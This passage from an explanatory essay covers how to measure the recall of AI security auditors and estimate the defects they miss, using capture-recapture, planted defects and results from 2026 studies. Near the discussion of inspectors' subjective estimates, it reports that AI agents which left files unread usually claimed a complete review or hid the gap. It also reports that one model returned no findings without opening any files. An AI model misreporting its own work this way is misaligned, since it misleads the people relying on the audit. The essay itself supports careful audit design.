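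Strict checking reduces false reports but also discards real ones. Galea Curmi and Wilde had each model re-examine its own findings, then reviewed 1,232 reports that 12 of the models had rejected. Of these, 680 (55%) were real. Many of these real reports repeated a defect that the same run had kept in another report. With each defect counted once per run, the runs kept 3,979 confirmed defects and lost 455, or about 10%. Another 27 confirmed defects appeared only in rejected reports, so no one reading the filtered results would have known of them.

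The effect on an estimate depends on which reports the filter discards. The table shows four filters applied to the original example, which has 40 defects and no false reports.

| What the filter discards | A's list | B's list | In common | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all reports, independently at random | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 40 |
| Half of the defects, whoever reports them | 10 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
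| Half of the singletons | 15 | 15 | 10 | 22.5 |
| All of the singletons | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the filter discards real defects at random, it doesn't bias the estimate. It removes some defects that only one reviewer reported, but it also leaves some shared defects with only one report, and the two effects balance. The effect is the same as if each reviewer had been less thorough, although the smaller overlap makes the estimate less certain.

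The second filter is like the validator for the photo-sharing service, whose test copy had only one user account. That validator would reject every report about one user reading another's albums, no matter how many reviewers found the problem. The estimate then covers only the defects that could pass the validator, but the owner might think it covers all defects.

Filters that favour agreement do the most harm, because the formulas estimate the number of missed defects from singletons, the defects that only one reviewer reported. Reviewers seldom make the same false report, so discarding singletons does remove most false reports. But if a filter removes every singleton, any estimate of missed defects based on overlap will be zero.

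Checking a random sample takes less work than validating every report and avoids this bias. In the earlier example, each reviewer adds ten different false reports, so each has 20 reports that the other doesn't share, and the formula gives 20 × 20 / 10 = 40 missed defects. If a sample shows that half of these singletons are real, the owner can use 10 × 10 / 10 = 10 instead, without knowing which of the unchecked reports are false. The sample has to be fairly large, though. If the owner checks only ten singletons and finds five real, the true share could be anywhere from 19% to 81%, which puts the estimate anywhere from about 1 to 26 missed defects.

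## Measuring recall with planted and known defects

If auditors have found nothing real, the code's owner can't estimate the auditors' recall from overlaps or repeated findings. The owner can still measure it using defects that the owner knows about and the auditors don't, either by planting defects in the code or by testing the auditors on other code whose defects are already known.

### Error seeding

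In the 1970s Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed planting defects to measure how many a search finds, a method known as *error seeding*. The owner plants $S$ defects and keeps a private list of them. The auditor then reports $s$ of the planted defects and $n$ real ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, recall is about $s/S$ for both, and the estimated number of real defects is

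$$\hat N=\frac{n}{s/S}=\frac{nS}{s}$$

The Lincoln-Petersen formula gives the same answer if the owner uses the list of planted defects in place of the first reviewer's report and subtracts $S$ from the total.

Suppose the owner plants 40 defects and the auditor finds 28, a recall of 0.70. If the auditor also reports seven real defects, the code probably contained ten, and three remain. If it reports no real defects, the formula gives a total of zero, as the overlap formulas do. But the owner measured recall using only the planted defects, so the 0.70 can still be used to calculate the zero-findings limit.

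Because the owner planted only 40 defects, the 95% interval for the auditor's true recall is wide, from 0.55 to 0.82. At the lower end, a clean report is consistent with up to three real defects. If the auditor is only half as likely to find a real defect as a planted one, the lower end drops to 0.27, and a clean report is consistent with up to nine.

| Recall for real defects | Real defects a clean report allows |
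|---|---|
| 0.70, as measured | Up to 2 |
| 0.55, the lower end of the interval | Up to 3 |
| 0.35, half the measured recall | Up to 6 |
| 0.27, half the lower end | Up to 9 |

Planting more defects would hardly change this. If the owner planted 160 and the auditor found the same share, the lower end would rise only to 0.62, and a report of no findings would still be consistent with three real defects. To rule out even one real defect, the owner would have to plant at least 73 defects and the auditor would have to find them all. The larger uncertainty is whether planted defects resemble real ones. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) notes that error seeding assumes the two are equally difficult to detect.

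Planting defects in the audited code also exposes failed runs. If a run reports none of the 40 planted defects, the owner can discard it. The owner can detect a skipped folder this way only if it contains a planted defect.

### Defects planted by hand or by a model

People who plant defects by hand can choose the type and location of each one and check that it works. From 2023 to 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for automated security systems. The organisers made most of the 63 vulnerabilities in the final by hand. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK* that the organisers based these on old vulnerabilities but wrote new versions, so that the competing models could not have learned the answers in training.

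Recall measured this way applies only to the kinds of defect that were planted. Competitors in the challenge proved they had found a defect by submitting an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. High recall on such defects is weak evidence that an auditor would find missing permission checks, which don't make a program crash.

An owner can save work by having a language model plant the defects, but the auditor may then recognise code like its own. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 108 web vulnerabilities, some of which they had planted with help from OpenAI and Anthropic models, and tested models from the same families on them. They warn that this could favour those models but can't measure the effect, because they didn't record which model planted which vulnerability. OpenAI's Codex Security, running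 the GPT-5.6 models that had helped with the planting, came last of the seven configurations they ranked, mainly because it reported the wrong lines.

Planted code may also stand out because it doesn't fit its surroundings. *Toward Scalable Automated Repository-Level Datasets for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) proposes a reviewer agent that checks the coding style of planted defects, whether a programmer would have had a plausible reason to write them, and whether they show signs of being synthetic. *GraftyVul* (2026) grafts real vulnerabilities found by the security company Nullify into other open-source programs. A script then confirms that each grafted vulnerability works by using it to read or change a hidden secret. Grafting keeps the original programmer's mistake, but the mistake may still look odd in its new setting.

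### Automatic mutation

A mutation tool creates a *mutant* by making one small change to working code, such as swapping an operator. It can produce thousands of mutants with little effort. Software testers justify the method with the *coupling effect*, the hypothesis that tests which catch simple faults also catch complex ones. On that basis, *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that the number of undetected mutants closely correlates with the number of defects left in a program.

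Mutants seem to be too easy for AI reviewers. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 models to judge hardware designs written in Verilog. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had both a mutant and a real bug that a code-writing model had made. The reviewers missed the mutant in 9 of 504 reviews and the real bug in 28 of 504. Recall was 98.2% for mutants and 94.4% for real bugs, so the reviewers missed real bugs about three times as often. An owner relying on the mutants would conclude that a clean report rules out even a single defect at the usual 5% level, since a reviewer would miss it only 1.8% of the time. For real bugs that chance is 5.6%, slightly too high to rule one out at that level.

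Some planted changes don't create a defect. Mahmud found six supposedly buggy designs that worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Before Mahmud removed them, they accounted for half of the bugs that reviewers had "missed". An owner who plants harmless changes like these will underestimate recall.

The owner makes the opposite error by crediting a lucky guess. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, called 74% of the buggy designs buggy but identified the actual defect in only 41%. It also rejected 41% of the correct designs. A planted defect should therefore count as found only if the auditor explains what is wrong.

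### Undoing old security fixes

Reverting a security fix restores a real mistake made by programmers, and the fix shows exactly where it is. However, the auditor may have learned about the flaw in training. It may also compare the code with a public version that still includes the fix, which makes the flaw much easier to find. In *AttackonCTF* (2026), four AI detectors that could draw on reference information about the original hardware designs found between 75% and 83% of the planted flaws.

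Reverted fixes are especially misleading when the auditor reviews a single change instead of a whole codebase. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* that a reverted fix centres the change on the lines that were later repaired. The changes that originally introduced flaws often did much else. In their collection of 265 such changes, the median change touched four files and 173 lines.

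The owner can instead return the whole codebase to its state just before the fix. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, did this with the private code of their employer, Airbnb. Airbnb's engineers, hired testers and outside researchers paid for each find had found the flaws. Models are unlikely to have seen these private flaws in training. However, the study kept a case only if a model could detect the vulnerability before the fix but not after it, which may have removed some flaws that are hard for any model to recognise.

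### Recently disclosed flaws

Flaws disclosed after a model's training data ends are a natural choice for these tests, but an agent with internet access can still look them up. In early trials for *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, some agents found the published reports, so the researchers told the agents not to browse.

Test designers can also tell the agent too much about the flaw. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VulnGym*, collected 184 public advisories from November 2025 to April 2026 to reduce the risk that models had seen them. But their main task gives the agent the advisory's title and description and asks it to locate the flaw. Even with that help, the best agent located only 23% of the 31 hardest cases, under a rule that required nearly exact line numbers. Because the agent was given a description of the flaw, an owner can't use this result as the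 recall of an auditor that doesn't know what to look for.

How much memorisation raises recall is unclear. *SWE-Test* (2026) cites an analysis that found a frontier model's rate of leaked solutions was about 14% on an older set of security puzzles. Yang and colleagues compared five models' recall on flaws fixed before and after each model's training cutoff. After they adjusted for the mix of projects and flaw types, recall on the newer flaws was 6.5 to 9.7 percentage points lower for four models and 2.6 points higher for the fifth. Each difference could be due to chance.

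*SWE-Test* objects more broadly that recall against any fixed list is biased, because nobody can list every vulnerability in a codebase. An agent gets no credit for finding a real defect that isn't on the list. In one Airbnb case, an agent missed the listed flaw but reported that five related addresses in the same service lacked permission checks.

This objection is partly right. An owner can measure recall with a representative sample of the defects, without a complete list. Known defects aren't representative, though, because somebody has already found them. In heavily audited code like curl's, recall on known defects is probably higher than recall on all defects.

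### Recall figures from 2026

The lowest recent figures are for access-control flaws. Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, tests models on *insecure direct object references*, in which a user reaches someone else's data by changing an identifier. The private-album flaw in the photo-sharing service is one of these. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (August 2026) used 144 confirmed flaws in four codebases. Claude Opus 5 found 38% of them, the best result for a model without a specialised harness. GPT-5.6 Luna found 35% and DeepSeek V4 Flash found 7%. Claude Mythos, running inside Anthropic's security product, found 14%.

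At those rates, a clean report from Opus 5 would allow up to six access-control flaws, and one from Mythos up to 20.

Semgrep sells the harness for which it reports 72%, so it benefits if models look weak on their own. The comparison with Mythos is also uneven, because a language model judged the Mythos findings while a fixed matching rule judged the others, and because Mythos was looking for many types of flaw at once. A better-supported result is that one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had 6.5 times as much recall in one harness as in another. Recall therefore depends on the whole configuration, and an owner can't apply a model's figure from one tool to another.

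Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) attributes most of the misses to where models look. Models exploring a codebase on their own missed up to 90% of the addresses at which the program accepts requests. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri gave each agent a list of files to audit and found much higher recall, which fits that explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 71% of 49 flaws (95% interval 58% to 82%), GPT-5.5 found 61% and Claude Opus 4.7 found 37%. Access-control flaws were common among the 49, but the code and the mix of flaws differed from Semgrep's, so the list of files may not explain the whole gap.

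The same agents did worse when they reviewed the change that had introduced a flaw. Across 40 such changes, GPT-5.5 found 52.5% of the flaws, Sonnet 32.5% and Opus 17.5%. For this task, the agents had instructions to prefer missing a theoretical problem to raising a false alarm. In 12 of the 40 cases, Opus reported no findings without opening any files.

For other web flaws, *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, a university-led study, tested six models on four WordPress plugins, each with one known flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw in 63% of its runs, and the other models in 35% to 48%. With only four flaws, these averages depend heavily on which flaws were chosen. All six models found the path traversal at least once, but in 90 runs none found the stored cross-site scripting flaw, which saves an attacker's script on the site for other visitors' browsers to run.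 Tal and colleagues' larger web test measured recall of 79% for Claude Opus 5 and 82% for the analyser their employer sells.

Yang and colleagues, most of them at the University of Illinois, provide the best recent breakdown by type. Their flaws come from nine projects written in C, C++ and Rust, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Each agent saw the change that had introduced a flaw and could read the rest of the code. To get credit, it had to explain the cause. These are the results for four of the eight models:

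| Type of flaw | Cases | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 sol | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 125 | 86% | 82% | 84% | 70% |
| Logic error | 86 | 62% | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Integer overflow | 44 | 68% | 80% | 84% | 45% |
| Concurrency | 10 | 60% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| All | 265 | 74% | 76% | 78% | 56% |

These figures are probably too high for an audit of a whole codebase, because the change led the agent to the right file in nearly every case. They also go out of date quickly. With the same harness and settings, GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found.

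Measured recall depends heavily on the scoring rule. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw. Yang and colleagues also ran the agents on versions of the changes in which the flaw had been fixed. Giving credit for any report in the right file would have counted the fixed flaw as found in 75% of those runs.

The eight models also tended to miss the same flaws. There were 23 flaws that none of them found, and if they had missed flaws independently, the expected number would have been less than one.

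### Recall in files with many defects

Planting many defects at once saves audit runs, but it can change the recall that the owner wants to measure. Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, had a model rewrite source files to contain one, three, five or nine types of flaw. They then asked five models to list the types present in each file. Recall usually fell sharply as the number of flaws rose:

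| Flaws planted per file | Llama 3.3 70B, C | GPT-4o mini, C | Llama 3.3 70B, C++ | Llama 3.3 70B, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 90% | 82% | 51% |
| 3 | 62% | 53% | 44% | 40% |
| 5 | 54% | 40% | 37% | 51% |
| 9 | 46% | 30% | 45% | 59% |

Python is an exception. Recall there was low for a single flaw and highest for nine. (The study's Python figures for a fifth model, Mistral Small 3.2, repeat its C figures digit for digit, which is probably a copying error.)

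*MultiVulnBench* (Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect across 20,000 files. Mistral named exactly the right set of flaws in 95.8% of JavaScript files with one flaw, but in only 5.2% of those with nine. The earlier study includes the same two percentages and shares four authors with this one, so *MultiVulnBench* is not independent confirmation. It also warns that files with some numbers of flaws had too uniform a mix of flaw types, which inflated the scores. This may explain some of the rises in the table.

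Part of the fall in recall could come from the planting. If the rewriting model left out some of the nine flaws it was asked to insert, the tested models would appear to miss flaws that were never there. The tested models are also old, mostly from 2024, and they answered from a single prompt without tools. Current agents can reread a file and search it for one type of flaw at a time. They also don't necessarily stop after finding one flaw. Sonnet 4.6 reported an average of five other problems in the Airbnb cases it missed. It is an open question whether current agents' recall still falls as the number of defects grows, but an owner could test this directly.

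If recall does fall, the direction of the error depends on how the test differs from the audit. Suppose an auditor behaves like Llama on C code, and an owner measures its recall on a copy with nine planted defects in each file. The measured recall is 46%, so a clean report on the original code seems consistent with up to four real defects. But the auditor would find a lone defect 94% of the time, so the correct limit is one, and the owner has erred on the safe side by overestimating how many defects the auditor could have missed.

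Testing with one defect per file can dangerously overestimate recall on files with several defects. If a real file contains nine defects and the auditor finds four, an owner who assumes 94% recall would conclude that the auditor had found nearly all of them, when five remain.

Planting defects in the same copy that the auditor searches for real ones avoids this mismatch, because the planted and real defects are in the same crowded files. But the crowding may make the audit worse. If the auditor stops after reporting a few planted defects, it may miss a real one it would otherwise have found.

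Concentrating planted defects in a few files also makes the measurement less precise than it looks. In JavaScript files that had nine flaws each, Mistral found 41% of the flaws. If it had found each one independently, it would have found all nine in about 0.03% of these files, but it did so in 5.2%. It seems to have done well on some files and badly on others. The interval of 0.55 to 0.82 for finding 28 of 40 defects assumes 40 independent trials, but 40 defects in five files could be equivalent to far fewer independent trials.

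## How accurate the estimates were when the true count was known

Researchers can use material with known defects to test the formulas as well as the reviewers. After the reviewers search it, a researcher applies a formula to their reports as if the total were unknown, then compares the estimate with the real total. Researchers ran several such tests with human inspectors in the 1990s. Few people have done the same with AI reviewers, but data collected for other purposes can provide some of the missing evidence.

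### Inspections at NASA

The most thorough test is *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001). It uses inspections from 1994 and 1995 at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where software professionals searched for defects in requirements documents, which state what a program must do. A document describing a cash machine contained 29 defects, and one describing a parking garage contained 27. Two specifications for satellite ground software contained 15 each, except that one had 18 in the first round. The experimenters revised the documents between rounds, so the study counts them as eight documents, each with six to eight inspectors.

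The defects were real mistakes. Those in the first two documents came from the original drafting, and NASA had found the others later in development. The experimenters put the defects back before the inspections.

Briand and colleagues formed every possible team of two, three or four from each document's inspectors, which gave 139 teams of two, 211 of three and 195 of four. They applied six estimators to each team's results: the standard ones for M0 and Mt, the jackknife, and three by Chao. For each estimate, they calculated the relative error, which is the estimated total minus the true total, divided by the true total. They considered an estimator impractical if its median error was more than 20%, and too risky if it occasionally gave extreme values.

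Most estimates were too low, especially for the smallest teams:

| Estimator | Median error with two inspectors | Median error with three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | −36% | −28% |
| Mt | −45% | −34% |
| Jackknife | −52% | −28% |

Chao's estimator for unequal detectability had a smaller median error, but a few of its estimates were far too high. The largest error by any estimator was an estimate 15 times the true total, for a team of three.

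No estimator was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. The group's earlier paper, *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (1997), had already advised against using the method with such small teams. The later study makes an exception for organisations that have shown the method works for them, because another researcher had since got reasonable results with three inspectors.

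A percentage error in the estimated total means a larger percentage error in the number missed. Suppose three inspectors find 15 of the 29 defects in the cash-machine document. An estimate 28% too low gives a total of 21, so six defects seem to remain when 14 actually do.

The jackknife did worst with two inspectors partly because it can then add at most half as many defects as they found. A median error of −52% therefore means that a typical pair had found between a third and a half of the defects, too few for the formula to make up the difference. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the jackknife. In 27 of the 139 pairs, the inspectors had no defect in common, so M0 and Mt gave no estimate and the study left those pairs out of the medians for those two methods. The jackknife still gave estimates for those pairs, probably very low ones.

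### Four or more inspectors

With at least four inspectors, the estimators that allow for some defects being harder to find than others had median errors of 5% to 16%. Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife for teams of four, and either the jackknife or Chao's estimate for teams of five. They advise caution when Chao's estimate is more than about 50% above the others.

Allowing for differences in skill between inspectors did little to improve the estimates. The study suggests this was because the inspectors were all experienced professionals in a mature organisation. AI reviewers can differ much more. In Yang and colleagues' test, recall ranged from 56% to 78% among just four models, so the estimator that worked best for the inspectors may not work best for AI reviewers.

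The study also drew random subsets of the defects to imitate documents with 6 to 24 defects. The median errors hardly changed above about 12 defects. Below 12, Chao's estimate could not be calculated for 20% of the four-inspector teams, because no defect had been found by exactly two people. The jackknife failed for only 1%. An AI audit that finds one or two vulnerabilities has less data than almost any of these teams had.

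The test was easier than a real audit in two ways. The experimenters had a list of the defects, so they didn't need to judge whether a report was real, and two people merged the duplicates by hand. The true counts include only defects that somebody had found, so if the documents contained others, the estimates were even further below the truth.

### Correcting for the usual error

If estimates are usually too low by a similar amount, an owner might simply scale them up. Briand and colleagues tried this. When past estimates have a median error of $e$, the correction multiplies each new estimate by

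$$k=\frac{1}{1+e}$$

For the jackknife with two inspectors, $e$ is −0.52 and $k$ is about 2.1. But individual errors vary widely around the median. Multiplying by $k$ turns an estimate that was exactly right into about twice the true number, while one that was 70% too low is still 38% too low.

The correction also multiplies the variance by $k^2$, so it adds the most scatter where the original estimates were worst. In the NASA data, it multiplied the variance of the jackknife for two inspectors by 3.7.

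Briand and colleagues tested the correction on each document in turn, using the median error from the other seven. When they combined the results for teams of three, more than half of the corrected M0 and jackknife estimates were within 20% of the truth. But on single documents, the corrected estimates were still too low where the originals had been much too low, and too high where the originals had been nearly right. They concluded that the correction doesn't work. An owner therefore can't use the average error from past audits to correct the next estimate.

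### Other tests with human inspectors

The first comparison with a known total used ordinary text instead of software documents. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, 1995), inspectors searched a text containing 38 planted spelling and grammar mistakes. The standard estimate was again too low. The researchers then sorted the mistakes into two classes by how many inspectors had found them, and estimated each class separately. With the dividing line at 40% of the inspectors, the estimate improved but was still too low. When they instead put the mistakes that only one inspector had found in a separate class, the estimate was too high. Someone has to choose the dividing line from experience, and that choice can change whether the estimate is too low or too high.

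Runeson and Wohlin (1998), *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections*, found the opposite error in C programs with 16 to 35 defects. The standard estimate for Mt was consistently too high, which they attributed to the inspectors having found almost every defect. An estimated total can't be lower than the number of defects already found, so at that point any large error must be an overestimate. Underestimates are therefore typical when recall is low or moderate, but an owner who doesn't know the recall can't be sure whether an estimate is too high or too low.

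Researchers also disagree about which estimator is best and how many inspectors it needs. Ecology textbooks suggest at least five trapping occasions, and preferably seven or ten, but Briand and colleagues found no quantitative evidence for those numbers. Using data from 73 inspectors, Walia, Carver and Nagappan (2008) found that *sample coverage* estimators suited inspections better than the jackknife. These estimators use the Good-Turing idea that many defects remain undetected when a large share of those detected were found by only one inspector. *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors on the Software Defect Estimates* (North Dakota State University, 2012) adds that these estimators need the fewest inspectors to be accurate, but it describes its results in nearly the same words as Walia and colleagues, so it may not be independent evidence.

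*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) reviewed the software studies. Most had evaluated estimators, and a majority of those evaluations recommended the jackknife. The review found that more experience of using the method in practice was needed. *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (Thelin, Petersson and Runeson, 2002) pointed out that most evaluations had tested single estimates, although intervals give the user more information.

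### Whether the estimates led to better decisions

An inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. Suppose a team should inspect a document again if it has found less than 57% of the defects. That is the average share that inspections find, according to a review cited by El Emam and Laitenberger. The cash-machine document has 29 defects, and the estimate is 21. If the inspectors have found ten, they calculate a recall of 48% and correctly inspect again, although their true recall is 34%. If they have found 15, they calculate 71% and wrongly stop, because their true recall is 52%. Estimates that are too low mainly cause this second kind of error, where a team stops too early.

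El Emam and Laitenberger simulated decisions about whether to inspect again, for two inspectors under 48 combinations of inspector skill, defect difficulty and the share of difficult defects. Decisions based on Chapman's estimate were better than never inspecting again. That is a low standard, but many companies didn't meet it. Over half the respondents to a survey at Hewlett-Packard had never reinspected anything, and AT&T sometimes skipped a second inspection even when its own data indicated that it should do one.

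A simpler method, asking inspectors what percentage of the defects they had found, did surprisingly well. In *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections* (El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich, 1999), 30 engineers at Bosch Telecom in Germany inspected code and then guessed this percentage. An engineer who found 15 defects and guessed 75% implied a total of 20. The median error of these totals was zero, and decisions based on them were consistently better than never inspecting again. A median of zero means only that the guesses were too high about as often as they were too low, so individual guesses could still be far off.

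Briand and colleagues accept that such guesses are useful but object that relying on them alone makes the decision less transparent. Guesses from AI auditors call for further caution because, in Smyth and colleagues' tests, agents that had left files unread usually claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. An owner would have to test an AI auditor's guesses on known defects before trusting them.

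The simulation shows what would happen if defects and inspectors behaved as the model assumes, and the Bosch study tested people's judgement instead of capture-recapture. None of this evidence comes from a field trial comparing how many defects reached customers from teams that used the estimates and teams that didn't.

### Two AI reviewers and 265 known flaws

The closest AI counterpart to this research is Daishiro Hirashima's VSAT (2026), which estimates how complete a language model's security audit of a web application is. According to Theodoro, it treats each of several audit "lenses" as a separate capture. Theodoro reports no comparison of VSAT's estimates with known defects. Such a comparison would be especially useful for this design because the estimate would be too high if the lenses look for different kinds of flaw and too low if they share blind spots.

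Yang and colleagues' results allow a direct check for one pair of AI reviewers, because the total number of flaws, 265, was known, as it was for the NASA documents. Each model's recall and the number of flaws that only one of them found imply that GPT-6 sol found 202 flaws and GPT-5.6 sol found 148, with 144 found by both.

| | GPT-5.6 sol found it | GPT-5.6 sol missed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 sol found it | 144 | 58 |
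| GPT-6 sol missed it | 4 | 59 |

An owner without the list of flaws would not know how many both models missed. The Lincoln-Petersen formula estimates that number as 58 × 4 / 144, or 1.6, but the true number is 59. The owner would conclude that the two models had found 99% of the flaws, when they had found 78%.

Chapman's formula gives a total of 208, and the 95% interval doesn't help because it ends at 211. These numbers wouldn't worry an owner, because the lists are long, the overlap is large and the interval is narrow.

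The odds ratio between the two models is about 37. Even an owner who allowed for a ratio of 20 would have estimated only 32 missed flaws. This is one pair of models from one developer, and the newer one found almost everything the older one did, so other pairs may give better estimates. But an owner might easily choose such a pair by running an older model and then its replacement.

Adding reviewers helps only if they differ. Snyk's test used five identical runs of Claude Opus 4.6, which meets the rule of at least four reviewers, yet the estimated total was 43% below the number on the reference list. That rule is based on people who read the documents separately and found different things, and nothing suggests that it holds for repeated runs of one model.

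### An interval that usually contained the truth

Theodoro provides the best recent evidence that capture-recapture can work, although it estimates the number of actions an AI agent took rather than the number of defects. The estimate uses two similar logs and a record of the system's final state, and a separate ledger of every action gives the true total.

Theodoro chose the estimator and the standard for success before the main runs, and predicted that the estimator would not meet that standard. The 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of the 277 runs scored (97%). The estimate was typically within about four actions of the true total, in runs of more than 300 actions. With only the two similar logs, the interval contained the true total in 10 of the same 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by 54 actions on average.

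The first result leaves out 23 of the 300 runs Theodoro had planned. These runs were set aside because they failed checks on timing or completeness, in most cases when the laptop running the experiment had gone to sleep or was on battery power. If those 23 count as failures, the interval contained the true total in 269 of 300 runs, or about 90%, which is too close to the chosen standard of 90% to show that the method meets it. Twenty of the 23 had left full records, and the interval contained the true total in 19 of them.

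These conditions were also far better than those of most audits. Each log missed between a fifth and a third of the actions on average, and the final state missed about two fifths, so every source had higher recall than most AI auditors. Each run had hundreds of actions to count, and few were alike, which made records of the same action easier to match.

### Failures that leave no sign

Theodoro also removed entries from complete logs to see what would make the estimate fail. The estimate assumes that the actions missing from both logs are as visible in the final state as the rest. To break that assumption, Theodoro removed a larger share of the actions that the final state couldn't show than of those it could.

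| Extra loss of those actions | Intervals that contained the true total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 65% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 40% | 52% |
| 80% | 91% |

With 20% extra loss, the intervals were barely wider than before, so a user would have had no warning. With 80% extra loss, they contained the true count again, but only because their average width had grown from 39 actions to 1,903. A small violation of the assumption was therefore more misleading than a large one, which made the intervals obviously too wide to be useful.

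Other faults were just as hard to notice. When the logs lost entries in blocks of 12 instead of one at a time, the usual interval contained the true count 56% of the time. Widening the interval to allow for such blocks raised this to 95%, but made it two and a half to three times as wide. An auditor that skips a folder causes the same kind of block loss.

The NASA inspections show the same pattern. Of the three estimators in the table, the jackknife was the most consistent for teams of two but also the least accurate. A user comparing several teams' estimates would have found that they agreed well with each other but were only about half the true count.

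Parit Kansal (2026) applied capture-recapture to language models that looked for wrong labels in a dataset. As Theodoro summarises the result, the method's intervals were valid but too wide to improve on a count of the errors the models had found.

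## Designing an AI audit whose completeness can be estimated

Most of what an estimate needs has to be in place before the first reviewer starts. An owner can't make two reviewers independent after they have shared notes, or find out which files a run opened if nobody kept a log. In an invented example, the owner of a booking service for a chain of clinics can afford two AI auditors to review its code, which is about 60,000 lines long.

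### Preparing the code

The owner gives both auditors the same copy of the code, including its settings and the libraries it uses. Developers can keep working on the live service, but nobody repairs the copy until both auditors have finished, so both search for the same defects. The copy excludes the version history because an auditor could spot planted defects by comparing versions.

Next the owner writes down that a defect is a fault that an outsider or a logged-in patient can exploit on a test copy, and that faults removed by the same fix count as one defect. If it is unclear whether two reports describe the same defect, the owner calculates the estimate twice, once treating them as the same defect and once as different ones.

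A developer who takes no further part in the audit then plants 20 defects, modelled on past mistakes in the service, and checks that each one works. Planted defects are often easier to find than real ones, and copying real mistakes reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

### Running the auditors and checking their reports

Reviewers differ most when they use different methods, so an owner could combine an AI agent with a fuzzer, a static analyser or a human tester who knows how clinics use the service. Each needs to work separately and produce its own list of findings. Giving an AI agent a static analyser as a tool isn't enough, because the agent may not use it. Cloudflare connected Semgrep's analyser to its hunter agents, and they didn't use it once in a month.

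The clinics' owner starts with two AI agents that use different harnesses and models from different developers. GitHub also suggests using different models for repeated audits, and warns that a second run can give entirely different results. Each agent writes its own threat model, because a shared one would give both the same blind spots.

A second model that only checks the first model's findings doesn't produce a second list. Cloudflare has one model search for vulnerabilities and another judge the findings, which removes false reports but can't reveal a defect that the first model missed.

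Both harnesses log the code that their agents examine. Cloudflare divides each repository into cells, one for each combination of an area of the code and a class of attack, and creates new tasks for cells that look under-tested. In the clinics' audit, the logs show that neither agent opened the module that imports old paper records. That module has about 4,000 lines and no planted defects. The owner has no time to send the agents back, so the results can't support any claim about that module.

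Checking the reports is a separate step because an agent that looks for vulnerabilities and confirms them at the same time often dismisses real ones, according to an industry body, the Open Source Security Foundation, in the announcement of its October 2026 guide for developers (OpenSSF, 2026). The checker shouldn't know which agent filed a report, how many agents filed it, or which defects are planted. Planted defects then test the checker too, because the owner knows it has made a mistake if it rejects a report of one.

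The two agents file 58 reports. Of these, 14 are false, 22 describe planted defects and 22 describe real ones. After matching, the results are:

| Defects | Found by both | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 6 | 6 | 4 | Unknown |
| Planted | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

### Two estimates of what the agents missed

The agents found 16 real defects. If they worked independently and every defect was equally easy to find, they missed 6 × 4 / 6 = 4. If they tend to miss the same defects, the number is higher:

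| Odds ratio between the agents | Estimated missed | Estimated total | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20 | 80% |
| 3 | 12 | 28 | 57% |
| 10 | 40 | 56 | 29% |

Chance widens each of these. Even with an odds ratio of exactly 1, Sadinle's 95% interval runs from 0 to 24 missed defects.

The planted defects give a second estimate of the number missed. Together the agents found 15 of the 20, a recall of 75%. If they found real defects at the same rate, the 16 they found imply a total of 16 / 0.75 = 21.3, so they missed about five. The 95% interval for recall runs from 53% to 89%, which puts the number missed between 2 and 14.

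The owner can also use the planted defects to choose a plausible odds ratio, because the number of these that both agents missed is known. Their odds ratio is 7 × 5 / (5 × 3) = 2.3, but with so few defects the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 15, so they can't rule out the bottom row of the table.

The estimates of four and five missed defects are close, even though the two methods make different assumptions. The first assumes that the agents are independent, while the second assumes that planted defects resemble real ones. If either assumption were badly wrong, the estimates could have differed widely. For example, if the agents had found only five of the 20 planted defects, the second estimate would have been 48 missed instead of five. The agreement is therefore some evidence that the agents' blind spots don't overlap much for the kinds of defect the developer planted.

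It is much weaker evidence that only about five defects remain. Suppose the service contains 36 further defects in how it applies the clinics' own privacy rules. Neither model detects them, and the developer who planted the 20 didn't think of that kind of mistake. The agents would then have missed 40 defects, but the counts in the first table and both estimates would stay the same. People and models that learned about security from the same sources could easily all miss this kind of defect.

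The intervals are also so wide that the closeness of the estimates is partly luck. Both calculations start from the same 16 defects, so a mistake in checking the reports would affect both.

### Why a clean second run changes so little

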